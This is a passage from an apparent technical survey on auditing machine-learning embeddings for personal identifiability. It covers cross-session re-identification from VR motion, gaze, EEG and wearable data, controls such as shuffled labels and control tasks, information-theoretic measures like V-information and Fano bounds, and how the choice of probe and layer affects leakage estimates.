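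Todt and colleagues suspect that the type of classifier contributed. Most of the radar and WiFi systems were softmax classifiers, which learn to map a sample directly to a name, while most of the camera systems learned to compare samples. The usual identity probe is also a softmax classifier, so the same concern applies to it. However, the two types of classifier mostly ran on different sensors, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the classifier from that of the signal.

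They also leave open whether these signals contain any stable trait that a better system could find. A low score in a new session can mean that nothing lasting is there, or that the classifier relied on session cues instead of lasting ones. Miller, Han and colleagues (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personal Identifiability of Virtual Reality Motion Over Time*, found a clear case of the second. They recorded the head and hand movements of 232 students who met in virtual reality (VR) for eight weekly discussions. A classifier using an earlier study's features identified only 7.8% of sessions from later weeks. When they removed the two coordinates for where the student stood in the virtual room, accuracy rose to 25.3%. Those coordinates had misled the classifier because students stood in different places each week.

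After further improving the features, Miller and colleagues reached 31.7% accuracy when they trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two, and 67.2% when they trained and tested within the same sessions with a one-minute gap. Both figures are far above the chance level of 0.4%, so the movements contained lasting information as well as session cues. Accuracy also fell as the number of weeks between training and testing grew.

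Recording people in more sessions helped more than recording them for longer. One minute from each of four sessions identified people in a new session better than thirty minutes from each of two. This makes sense because a cue that changes between one person's sessions doesn't reliably identify that person, so the classifier has to rely on other cues. Even so, a single minute from the test session worked better than thirty minutes from every other session.

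A later study, *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion* (2024), found the same pattern. It measured AUC, which is 50% for random guessing and 100% for perfect separation of two people. In one comparison, AUC was 96.1% within a session and 77.7% between sessions, and the gap was widest when the classifier was trained on few sessions. The study suggests that different characteristics identify a person within one session than across sessions.

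Accuracy can collapse over longer periods. Grandhi and Samet (2025), in *Evaluating the long-term viability of eye-tracking for continuous authentication in virtual reality*, used eye movements from 407 people, recorded in three rounds over 26 months. One of their neural networks identified 97.1% of samples when training and test data both came from the first round. The same kind of network identified 7.8% of samples from the last round, and 98.7% when other data from that round was added to the training set.

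Grandhi and Samet conclude that people's gaze patterns change over time and that regular retraining solves the problem. The experiment doesn't establish that gaze patterns change. In the retrained test, some of the enrolment data again came from the same round as the test data, so accuracy would also recover if the network were recognising how the headset sat that day. Each round included two sessions about half an hour apart. Training on one and testing on the other would have helped to separate a change in the person from a change in the fit of the headset.

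Other evidence shows that identifying information can persist across recording sessions. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, trained attackers on one EEG session and tested them on another. The strongest attacker identified the right person in 90.8% of individual trials, both in a dataset of nine people (chance is 11.1%) and in one of 54 (chance is 1.9%). These attackers used the way signals at different electrodes vary together, not an encoder's embeddings. A direct comparison of distances, without a classifier, found that two sessions from the same person were less than half as far apart as sessions from different people. Bindra's probe, which used an encoder's embeddings, also scored far above chance on a new session.

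Results for EEG still depend heavily on the method. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, one classifier's equal-error rate across sessions was between 46% and 50%, where 50% is chance. A simpler classifier, which compares each sample with a person's average, had a rate of 31% to 35% on the same pairs of sessions. As with the VR students, one failed attempt to recognise people in a new session is weak evidence that the signal contains no lasting information about identity.

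Some other signals still identify people well across sessions. *Learning Cardiac Features* reports that identification from heart signals easily reaches 99% across sessions, at least when the system chooses from a fixed list of people. *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users* (2023) almost always took its training and test data from different days. It argues that height and arm length can distinguish tens or hundreds of users, but that distinguishing 50,000 also requires patterns in how they move.

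### Whether recognising a device or a room is a privacy leak

Vimalkanth and Mitra argue that a cue does not have to be a biological trait to count as a leak. An attacker can use any cue that the system discloses and that is stable enough to identify an enrolled user. Suppose the insurer receives an hour of wristband embeddings, with only the first ten minutes labelled with the wearer's name. A tight strap would link the remaining fifty minutes to the wearer as effectively as a distinctive gait, and the insurer could then connect anything those minutes revealed about the wearer's health to a named person.

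Websites already track people through their devices. Miller and colleagues note that a browser's version, operating system, language and time zone can together distinguish it from other browsers. A website can then use these details to follow the person who uses the machine. A device cue can also last a long time. If someone keeps the same wristband for three years, their recordings will contain its calibration error for three years.

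One reason to treat session cues differently from personal traits is that an attacker can exploit a session cue only with named samples from the same session, and someone who has those will often already know who was there. Session cues also don't help link this month's records to last year's. Muhaimin and Nagarajan warn about this kind of linking, because someone who combines a person's data across releases, sites or years can then draw more reliable conclusions about their health. A company can also correct for brightness or calibration, and a user can loosen a strap or buy a new headset, but nobody can easily change their gait or the electrical patterns of their brain.

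Which side is right depends largely on what named data the recipient will have. A partner with a steady supply can enrol everyone again in each new session, and Grandhi and Samet's retrained networks suggest that this would work whether the networks were recognising eyes or headsets. For this partner, a same-session score is a fair measure of the risk, even if the probe is using the headset strap. A recipient with only old named data can use only features that persist across sessions, so a same-session score could greatly overstate the risk.

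If the wristband company streams embeddings to an insurer that knows some of the wearers, the auditor should therefore test the probe within sessions as well as between them. If the company plans to release last year's embeddings under new codes, the auditor should train the probe on one month's data and test it on another month's. If customers are likely to replace their bands in the meantime, some test participants should also change bands between the two months.

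## Whether the score comes from the embedding, the probe or the raw data

Testing on a later session removes only one source of doubt about a high score. The auditor's code may still contain an error, the probe may have memorised something other than the person, or the raw movement data may have made the wearers easy to tell apart before the encoder processed it. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) recommends a separate control for each alternative explanation, meaning an extra run that changes one thing to test that explanation.

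### Shuffled names

The easiest control is the name shuffle that auditors already use to check the chance level. If the probe scores clearly above 1/N on names shuffled among the samples, the pipeline probably has an error, such as using the test labels to choose settings. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* ran published emotion classifiers on shuffled training labels and still got 55% to 62%, where chance was 50%. The published code had kept whichever training round did best on the test data.

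Auditors usually shuffle many times and count how often a shuffled run matches the real score. Zare used 100 shuffles, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099, when no shuffled run matches. Auditors must refit the probe after every shuffle. In simulations with no real effect, *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) found that a test that refitted the probe gave false alarms 2% to 2.5% of the time. Resampling the test items without refitting the probe gave false alarms up to 8.7% of the time, above the intended 5%.

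Shuffling the name labels sample by sample cannot show whether a probe relies on a session shortcut. Suppose the probe recognises one wearer by a tight strap. In the real data, all 120 half-minute windows from that wearer's hour of recording are labelled with the same name. After shuffling, they are labelled with dozens of different names, and the tight strap no longer predicts any of them. Accuracy falls to chance, just as it would if the probe had relied on the wearer's gait.

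In Zare's experiments, a linear probe perfectly distinguished recordings from two EEG datasets, with an AUC of 1.000 for all five encoders tested. With shuffled labels, the AUC was between 0.488 and 0.506. This shows that the probe depended on the real labels, but not whether it used differences in equipment, processing or patients, because the datasets differed in all three.

Shuffling names between whole recordings doesn't help either if each wearer has only one recording. Giving all of A's windows B's name, and all of B's windows C's name, only renames the wearers, so the probe's accuracy stays the same.

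### Made-up users

If every wearer has two sessions, the auditor can build a control that does expose the shortcut. The auditor pairs A's first session with B's second, B's first with C's second, and so on, ending with the last wearer's first and A's second. This makes 50 made-up users, each with as much data as a real one. For the made-up users and then for the real ones, the auditor trains a probe on part of every session and tests it on a later part of the same sessions.

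A probe that recognises only lasting traits cannot score above 50% on the made-up users, because half of A's windows belong to one made-up user and half to another, and nothing lasting about A distinguishes the two halves. Anything above 50% must come from differences between the sessions. If probes score 96% on real users and 94% on made-up users, session cues alone are enough to produce nearly all of the score on real users. As in the gaze audit, this comparison does not show which cues the probe for real users relied on.

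A low score on made-up users is harder to interpret because each user's two sessions come from different people. The sessions may lie far apart in the embedding space, and a linear probe may be unable to give both the same label. The auditor can avoid this problem by training a probe to predict which of the 100 sessions a window came from. The 50% limit for lasting traits still applies.

The EEG emotion study used a similar design to test whether encoders recognised emotions or only the videos people were watching. It sorted the videos into made-up categories, each containing one video from each emotion, so recognising the emotion could not help. On one dataset, where chance was 20%, two classifiers scored 39 and 47 percentage points higher on videos from their training data than on new videos, with new test subjects in both cases. The encoders had therefore retained information about individual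 videos that carried over between people.

### Control tasks

Made-up users are an example of a control task, a method that Hewitt and Liang developed for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Researchers had trained probes to predict each word's part of speech and taken high accuracy as evidence that the model represented grammar. Hewitt and Liang asked whether the probe might have learned the task by itself.

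To find out, they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar is useless for predicting these tags. The probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
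|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags, but it memorised random tags almost as well as it predicted real ones. Cutting it from 1,000 hidden units to 10 made memorising harder and barely reduced its accuracy on the real ones. Dropout, a popular way to restrain neural networks by randomly switching off units during training, did not reliably help. Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials, rather than to thermometers, as Alain and Bengio had done.

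"Control task" now refers to two kinds of control. Braun uses it for labels drawn at random for each sample, which test the pipeline. Hewitt and Liang's random labels are consistent, so a probe can learn them and apply them to new samples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds. Its probes predict which internal states from a language model's reasoning can help the model recover an answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every position a fixed random label, and the other shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, so position alone does not explain their performance.

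The original method doesn't carry over directly to identity. Names are already arbitrary, so giving every wearer a random name and keeping it throughout recreates the identity task, and selectivity would be zero however much the embeddings leaked. Memorising which vectors go with which name is also what an attacker wants to do, and it is a real attack as long as the test samples are new. An auditor should worry about a probe that memorises some other grouping, such as the session, and made-up users test for this.

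Control tasks that give each session a random label only work if the test reuses the training sessions, because labels memorised in training don't help a probe on new sessions. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes the same argument about words, concluding that control tasks are unsuitable when none of the test words occurred in training.

### Description length

A probe can reach the same accuracy on two tasks even when one is much harder to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring this difficulty as well, by counting the bits that a sender with the embeddings and their labels needs to transmit the labels to a receiver with only the embeddings. If a probe they share gives the correct label a probability q, that label takes −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0.15 bits at 0.9.

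The receiver also needs the probe. In the simpler of their two methods, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without any probe, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to encode a larger block, then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ qᵢ

where t₁ is the size of the first block, and the sum covers all later labels, each encoded by a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

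On ELMo's lowest layer, a neural network probe scored 96.3% on random tags and 93.7% on real ones, so the random tags seemed the better match by accuracy alone. But encoding the random tags took about 302,000 bits, compared with only 173,000 for the real ones.

For identity, description length indicates how quickly an attacker could learn to recognise people. Suppose an auditor has 2,000 samples from 50 wearers and sends the first 100 names without a probe, at 5.64 bits each. With encoder A, the next 400 names take 2 bits each and the last 1,500 take 0.5 bits each, for a total of about 2,100 bits. With encoder B, they take 4 bits and 0.6 bits each, for a total of about 3,100. The final probes could be almost equally accurate, but A is more dangerous if the attacker has few labelled samples. Description length does not show which cue the probe uses, though, since a tight strap that makes a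 wearer easy to recognise would also shorten the code.

### An objection to selectivity

Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn a control task, because the task's labels are random. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption on the language model GPT-2 by replacing its trained weights with random ones. Control-task accuracy fell from 48.8% to 35.8% with a logistic regression probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% with a neural network probe, although it should have stayed the same if it depended only on the probe. With their own method, which trains a prompt for the model instead of a separate classifier, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%.

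This is probably because a probe must tell words apart before it can memorise their tags, and a trained model makes this easier. Control-task accuracy therefore measures the probe and the embedding together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, still presents selectivity as the check on high probe accuracy, but in a privacy audit, subtracting the control score can be misleading. If one encoder makes sessions easier to distinguish than another does, a probe on its embeddings will score higher on made-up users and selectivity will be lower, even though someone who receives those embeddings may learn more. An auditor should report both the real and control scores, not only the difference.

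### Random encoders and the browsing personas

To measure what training contributed, an auditor can run the same probe on an untrained copy of the encoder, one with the same architecture but random weights. A probe can often still tell inputs apart in the untrained copy, because each output is a random mixture of the inputs and different inputs usually give different outputs. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network that designs molecules. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, so training had added almost nothing that a linear probe could use to predict drug-likeness.

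Training can even make a property harder to read. Zare compared trained and untrained versions of REVE, a large EEG encoder. The trained version was better at detecting seizures, with an AUC of 0.793 against 0.691. The untrained version was better at classifying patients in a Korean hospital's recordings as healthy, mildly impaired or demented, scoring 0.667 against 0.570. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) tested six encoders and found that random weights matched or beat trained ones for half of them on sleep stages and emotions. None of these tasks is identification, but the results show why an auditor shouldn't assume that training put identity into an embedding.

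Comparing embeddings with random numbers can show that they contain identity, but testing whether training put it there requires an untrained copy of the model. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* reports that differences between subjects account for 13 to 89 times as much of the variation in embeddings as in matched random Gaussian numbers. Gaussian numbers contain nothing from the recording, while an untrained encoder passes on much of what the recording contains, so some of that gap could exist without any training.

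*PersonaFingerprint* compares probes on a trained encoder and a random one, using a label closer to identity. The researchers had AI agents browse ten websites, each agent following one of 15 written personas, such as a price-sensitive shopper or a sceptical fact-checker. A sixteenth class covered other browsing styles. They recorded only the sizes, directions and timing of encrypted packets, in windows of 1,000 packets. They trained an encoder to recognise the website, which it did about 93% of the time, then froze it and trained a small neural network probe to predict the persona. They trained an identical probe on a random encoder. All windows from one browsing session went into the same part of the data split, so the probe could not simply match neighbouring windows.

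The table gives approximate accuracy on five of the sites, where guessing would score 6.25%. The last column gives the accuracy of full classifiers trained on the traffic specifically to recognise personas.

| Website | Probe on random encoder | Probe on website encoder | Gap in points | Full persona classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 21% | 53% | 32 | 92% |
| CNN | 15% | 41% | 26 | 75% |
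| Yelp | 19% | 39% | 20 | 88% |
| YouTube | 27% | 49% | 22 | 86% |
| Reddit | 12% | 34% | 22 | 88% |

Training the encoder to recognise websites, without persona labels, made personas much easier to identify from its embeddings. The random encoder's embeddings also allowed better-than-chance identification on every site, so some persona information reaches the embedding without any training. Since the personas are scripts for software, the experiment doesn't show how well a probe could identify an individual human.

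The researchers call the gap "an empirical lower bound on persona information" in the trained encoder's embeddings. This is true in one sense, but the bound is lower than it needs to be. Someone who receives the Amazon embeddings can name the right persona 53% of the time, which is 47 points above chance. Subtracting the 21% that a random encoder would also have revealed understates what the recipient can learn. Apart from sampling error, the 53% is a lower bound on what a recipient could achieve, because a better attack could only raise it.

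An encoder computes its embedding from the packets alone, so the embedding cannot contain more information about the persona than the packets do. In symbols, I(P; Z) ≤ I(P; X), where P is the persona, X the packets, Z the embedding, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A claim that training added information about the persona is therefore wrong. Training can only change how much of the information in the packets the encoder keeps and how easy it is to read.

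A random encoder might keep more persona information than a trained one, but in a form that a small probe cannot use. A stronger probe might then reverse the gap, scoring, say, 80% on the random encoder and 70% on the trained one. The full classifiers' scores show that the traffic contains far more persona information than either small probe recovered. The gap therefore measures how much easier training made it for this probe to identify personas with this amount of labelled data.

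### Raw inputs and simple features

A random encoder still processes the data, so the auditor should also try the same probe on the raw recording and on a few simple features. In the gaze audit, people could be identified from six numbers about crop position and brightness almost as well as from the whole image. For EEG, Jeon and colleagues used signal strength in five frequency bands at each electrode, and none of their six frozen encoders beat this baseline at recognising emotions or imagined movements. For the wristband, the simple features might be the average and spread of acceleration along each axis, and the wearer's usual step rate.

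A weak baseline can make the encoder seem to contribute more than it does. A linear probe on raw movement data gives each moment in the window its own weight, so the same stride half a second later is a quite different input. The probe could score near chance even if the wearers' gaits were easy to tell apart. In Zare's seizure test, a random projection of the raw signal, which mixes all its values in fixed random proportions, had an AUC of 0.505, while the untrained encoder reached 0.691. Comparing REVE's 0.793 only with the raw projection would greatly overstate how much training added.

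The conclusion can even depend on which simple features the embedding is compared with. REVE had an AUC of 0.828 for distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, which was higher than the 0.806 of one set of hand-made features but lower than the 0.835 of a richer set.

But a larger feature set isn't always a stronger baseline. Braun simulated data in which the embeddings had no real advantage over the baseline features. A test based on the difference in accuracy wrongly found an advantage 3% of the time with 96 baseline features and 99% of the time with 1,200. The larger set contained an equally strong signal, but the probe needed more data to learn it, so baseline accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0%. Half a minute of movement sampled 50 times a second along three axes is 4,500 numbers, so a raw-data baseline for the wristband could easily have this problem.

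### What training added and what a recipient can learn

Suppose the wristband probe scores 60% on the trained encoder's embeddings, 45% on embeddings from an untrained copy and 55% on a dozen simple movement features, where chance is 2%. The difference between 60% and 45% shows the effect of training. Training made wearers somewhat easier for a linear probe to identify, but most of the 60% doesn't depend on training.

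The 60% figure is the one that matters for the insurer, which receives the embeddings. It makes no difference to a policyholder whether the encoder made their gait easier to recognise or only preserved it. The 55% from simple features would matter if the insurer also had the raw recordings, because the embeddings would add little to what it could already learn. But the company deletes the recordings after a week, and after that the embeddings may be the only data anyone could use to identify the wearer.

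The comparison with the untrained encoder helps the company decide what to do. If the untrained copy scored only 5%, something in the training would be making identity easy to read, and a different training task might make it harder. With the untrained copy at 45%, changing the task would probably not protect identity enough. The company would have to deliberately remove identity information from the embeddings or stop sharing them.

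## What "decodable" means and how the choice of probe decides it

The wristband probe's 60% came from logistic regression. A different kind of classifier, trained on the same embeddings and names, might score 45% or 80%. An auditor who calls identity decodable has to say which family of probes can predict it and under what test. It also helps to distinguish how much information about the wearer the embedding contains from how much of it a given family of probes can use.

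### How much information the embedding contains

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If 36 people are equally likely to have produced a sample, the uncertainty about who it was is log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits. This is the entropy of identity, H(Y), where Y is the person. Seeing the embedding Z usually leaves a smaller uncertainty, H(Y | Z), and the reduction is the mutual information:

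I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

It is 0 if the embedding is unrelated to the person, and 5.17 bits if the embedding always settles who the person is.

The definition of mutual information sets no limit on how much computation the recipient can use. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give the example of intercepted messages, which have high mutual information with the sender's plans even when encrypted, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. Similarly, if an embedding were the wearer's name, encrypted with a public key and fresh random padding each time, its mutual information with the name would be as high as possible, but no practical probe would identify the wearer better than chance.

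As with the browsing personas, an encoder cannot increase this quantity, because it computes the embedding Z from the recording X alone. This rule, I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X), is called the data-processing inequality.

An encoder may also lose no information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proves this for the language model BERT under the mild assumption that different sentences never produce exactly the same vectors. Someone could then in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

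The same reasoning applies to any encoder that gives every recording a distinct embedding, including one with random weights. Measured by mutual information, the raw recording, the trained encoder's embedding and the untrained encoder's embedding could all be equally revealing. That is correct for an attacker with unlimited data and computing power, but it does little to help a company choose between two encoders.

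### How much of it a probe can use

Xu and colleagues propose a measure that takes the recipient's limits into account. The auditor first chooses a predictive family V, which is a set of rules for turning an embedding into a probability for each name. All logistic regressions on the embedding form one such family. The family must include rules that ignore the embedding. The remaining uncertainty is then the lowest average loss that any rule f in the family can achieve:

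H_V(Y | Z) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | Z)

The V-information is the reduction compared with the best rule that ignores the embedding:

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

For 36 equally frequent people, H_V(Y) is again 5.17 bits. V-information equals mutual information if V contains every possible rule, and a smaller family gives the same value or a lower one. For the encrypted names, V-information is practically zero for any family of rules that an attacker could run.

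Logistic regression minimises this average loss in training, apart from the added penalty and the use of natural logarithms instead of bits. An auditor can therefore estimate V-information from an ordinary probe. If the probe's average loss on test samples from 36 people is 1.2 bits, the estimate is about 4 bits of usable information.

V-information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing data can increase it. Decrypting a message adds nothing to its mutual information with the sender's plans, but it greatly increases what an ordinary reader can use. Encoders can do something similar. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that useful features make existing information more usable without creating any. An encoder might output the length of a stride whenever the stride starts, which a linear probe can use far more easily than the raw movement data. Song and Raghunathan's text embeddings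 may be a real example of this effect.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can have high mutual information with a property but low usable information about it when it encodes the property in a highly nonlinear form.

Restricting the family also makes the quantity easier to estimate. Mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors, but Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate of V-information from n samples is probably close to the true value, with an error that typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The guarantee is weak for an audit of ordinary size. With 2,700 independent samples and a probe that never assigns any name a probability below one in a thousand, one of the two terms in their bound alone allows an error of about one bit in either direction at 95% confidence.

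### Turning accuracy into bits

Most audits report accuracy rather than loss. Fano's inequality converts an accuracy into a minimum amount of mutual information. Suppose a probe chooses among N equally likely people and is wrong with probability e. Someone who knows the probe's guess and wants the true name still needs two pieces of information:

- **Whether the guess is right.** This takes h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) bits on average.
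- **Who it was, if the guess is wrong.** This takes at most log₂(N − 1) bits, and the need arises only a fraction e of the time.

The uncertainty left after the guess is at most the sum of these, so

I(Y; Z) ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

The table applies this to two results from Vimalkanth and Mitra's gaze audit of 36 equally represented people.

| | Embedding | Gaze token |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.3% | 38.1% |
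| Error rate, e | 0.057 | 0.619 |
| h(e) | 0.315 | 0.959 |
| e log₂ 35 | 0.292 | 3.175 |
| Minimum information about identity | 4.56 bits | 1.04 bits |

The inequality holds for the probe's true accuracy, which the audit only estimated from 900 frames. If the probe's true accuracy on the token were 30%, the minimum would be 0.70 bits.

A probe's accuracy gives only a minimum for the information about identity in an embedding, because the embedding contains at least as much information as any guess computed from it and may contain far more. On the encrypted names, a probe would score 2.8% and Fano's inequality would give a minimum of zero, although the true figure is 5.17 bits.

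Even the best possible probe loses information when it reports only one name. If an embedding always narrows 36 candidates to two equally likely people, no probe can be right more than half the time. An accuracy of 50% implies at least 1.61 bits of information about the person's identity, but the embedding contains 4.17 bits. An attacker with a second source of information, such as the wearer's city, might then identify the person.

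The probe's probabilities can give a higher minimum for the mutual information. Pimentel and colleagues show that mutual information is at least H(Y) minus the probe's average loss. It exceeds this minimum by the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. In the two-person example, a probe that gives each candidate 50% has a loss of one bit, so the minimum is the full 4.17 bits. Overconfidence raises the loss and lowers the minimum. If a probe is right 38.1% of the time but always gives its first choice 90% and splits the rest evenly, its loss is 5.29 bits. The minimum from the loss is then below zero, while Fano's inequality still gives 1.04 bits. Both bounds are valid, so an auditor can compute both and keep the higher one.

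An upper limit on how well identity can be decoded has to come from something other than a probe's score. The gaze token has such a limit because it can take so few values. On the test frames it took only 28 of its 128 possible values, with an entropy of 4.21 bits, so it can contain at most that much information about identity there. A probe that sees only the token always gives the same name for the same value, so it could name at most 28 of the 36 people on those frames, which limits its accuracy to 77.8%. No comparable limit is known for the 192-number embedding.

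### Strong probes or simple ones

Linguists have argued about how powerful a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues favour the best-performing probe, however complex, because every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information and the best one gives the closest bound. Hewitt and Liang worry that a probe might learn the task by itself instead of revealing what the representation contains, but Pimentel and colleagues reject this distinction because the two are the same in information terms. They also see no reason to penalise memorising, since it is part of knowing a language.

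The argument for simple probes is that a powerful one can do much of the processing credited to the encoder. A large network that extracts grammar from BERT's vectors might also have extracted it from the raw sentence. A linear probe shows what information is readily accessible, for example to a small classifier that someone later trains on the embeddings. Pimentel and colleagues agree that ease of extraction is worth studying, but doubt that the number of layers in a probe measures it, because a network with one hidden layer can approximate almost any function if the layer is wide enough.

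Their experiments also show how hard it is to find the best probe. They compared BERT's vectors, which depend on the whole sentence, with fastText vectors, which are the same wherever a word appears. In theory BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because someone could work out the word from them and look up its fastText vector. For each estimate they trained 50 neural networks with different settings as probes and kept the one with the lowest validation loss. The estimate for BERT was still lower than the one for fastText in six of eleven languages, by 0.13 bits in Turkish. In those languages even the best of the 50 probes missed some of the information in BERT's vectors, which Pimentel and colleagues attribute to limited training data.

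The fastText comparison is an alternative to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds the two controls equivalent as long as the control is random. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a probe is for. Belinkov describes a later proposal to report both accuracy and complexity for a range of probes.

A privacy auditor has less reason than a linguist to avoid powerful probes. The linguist wants to know how a model organises language, and a probe that does the organising itself obscures this. The insurer wants names and can use any classifier to get them, including one that memorises. A linear probe that scores 90% shows that an attacker needs little skill, but if it scores 10%, the auditor has to try stronger probes before drawing any conclusion about safety.

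In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) audit medical-image embeddings by testing how well an attacker can infer whether a patient has a chest tube. They train both a logistic regression and a small neural network, and use whichever does better on validation data as the attacker.

Xu and colleagues trained representations on three datasets to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then attacked them with other families. The protection worked well against the family used in training, but other families usually extracted more information about the attribute.

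The "strongest" probe should mean the one that is most accurate on new samples when trained on the enrolment data the attacker is likely to have. With ten labelled samples per person, a large network may overfit and do worse than logistic regression.

### Four kinds of probe

| Probe | How it chooses a name | What it is good at detecting | What it tends to miss | Cost and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
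| Logistic regression | Compares weighted sums of the coordinates | Small differences spread over many coordinates | People whose samples form several separate clusters | Cheap and repeatable; mainly the penalty strength |
| Nearest neighbours | Takes the commonest name among the k closest enrolment samples | Small or scattered clusters | Identity in a few coordinates among many irrelevant ones | No training, but each query searches the stored samples; k, the distance measure and scaling |
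| Random forest | Lets many decision trees vote, each using yes-or-no tests on single coordinates | Thresholds, and coordinates that matter only in combination | Slight shifts across many coordinates | Moderate; number and depth of trees, with little need for scaling |
| Small neural network | Combines weighted sums through one or more nonlinear layers | Curved boundaries and combinations of coordinates | Patterns that need more enrolment data or better settings | Usually the most tuning; size, learning rate, stopping time and random seed |

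A linear probe assigns each person a single convex region of the embedding space, bounded by flat sides. If a wearer's walking and running embeddings lie far apart, with other people's in between, no such region can contain both groups and exclude the rest. A nearest-neighbour classifier can still identify the wearer, because a new running sample only has to be close to an earlier one from the same person.

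This limitation matters most when the vector is short. In the gaze audit, nearest neighbours beat the linear probe on the rounding error and on the three-number gaze direction, where they scored 84.6% and the probe scored 64.3%. On the 3,072-number lensless measurement, a linear probe scored 97.2%, slightly better than the neural network's 96.7%. With thousands of coordinates, flat boundaries have far more ways to separate 36 people.

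### The EEG emotion-recognition audit

Bindra ran all four kinds of probe on the same embeddings, which were computed from EEG recordings in SEED-IV, a public dataset in which 15 people each attended three sessions. The dataset represents each short window of EEG as 310 numbers, one for each of five frequency bands at each of 62 electrodes. Bindra trained an encoder to recognise four emotions, froze it, and fitted the probes to predict which person each window came from. The probes were trained on sessions 1 and 2 and tested on 12,330 windows from session 3.

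Bindra repeated the whole procedure with three random seeds, then again with shuffled names. Finally, Bindra measured how far two ways of hiding identity lowered the probes' accuracy. One removed the 12 directions in the embedding space that best distinguished the people. The other added random noise as large as the normal variation in each coordinate. The table gives average accuracies, where chance is 6.7%.

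| Probe | Training windows | Original embeddings | Shuffled names | 12 directions removed | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 25,245 | 48.1% | 6.6% | 29.8% | 34.1% |
| Neural network | 6,000 | 43.5% | 6.7% | 32.4% | 31.4% |
| Random forest | 6,000 | 36.6% | 6.7% | 34.0% | 29.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 6,000 | 35.0% | 6.7% | 26.4% | 28.5% |

All four probes identified people far more often than chance in a session they had not trained on, and fell to chance when the names were shuffled. The result therefore does not depend on a quirk of one classifier. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 48.1% among 15 equally frequent people implies that the embeddings contain at least 0.93 of a possible 3.91 bits of information about identity.

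The linear probe scores highest in the third column, but it had about 1,680 training windows per person and the others had 400, so the column doesn't reliably rank them as attackers. Bindra also limited the forest to 80 trees and the network to 40 training iterations. The network still scored only 4.6 points lower than the linear probe, less than the standard deviation of either score over the three seeds. To compare the families fairly, an auditor would give all four the same windows and tune each one. Bindra acknowledges that a fully optimised attacker might extract more.

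When the 12 directions are removed, the linear probe loses 18.2 points and drops to third place, while the random forest loses only 2.6 and moves from third to first. An auditor who ran only the linear probe would report an accuracy of 29.8%, even though a forest trained on a quarter of the data reaches 34.0%. The exact order is uncertain with only three seeds. But the forest's small loss makes sense, because removing directions that separate people's averages mainly lowers the accuracy of a probe that relies on weighted sums, and a forest can still use other patterns.

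Bindra trained the encoder to recognise emotions using data from the same 15 people that the probes later identified, whereas in the gaze audit Vimalkanth and Mitra trained their encoder on other people. The 48.1% is therefore a fair estimate for users whose recordings helped to train the product, but it may not hold for customers who join later.

### Which layer to probe

Auditors probe the final layer partly because recipients usually get its output and partly by convention. For most of their image encoders, He and colleagues take a summary vector from the end of the network, as earlier linear-probe studies did. For CLIP, which is trained on images and captions, they take the vector just before the last step, which projects it into a space shared with text. A service that stores the projected vector should audit that one instead.

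The final layer can understate what earlier layers reveal. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, trained small classifiers to identify speakers from each layer of four speech models, averaging each layer's output over the recording. These are the results for 20 Mandarin speakers, where chance is 5%:

| Model | Best layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 99.8% (layer 1) | 94.8% (layer 12) |
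| HuBERT | 99.5% (layer 5) | 95.3% (layer 12) |
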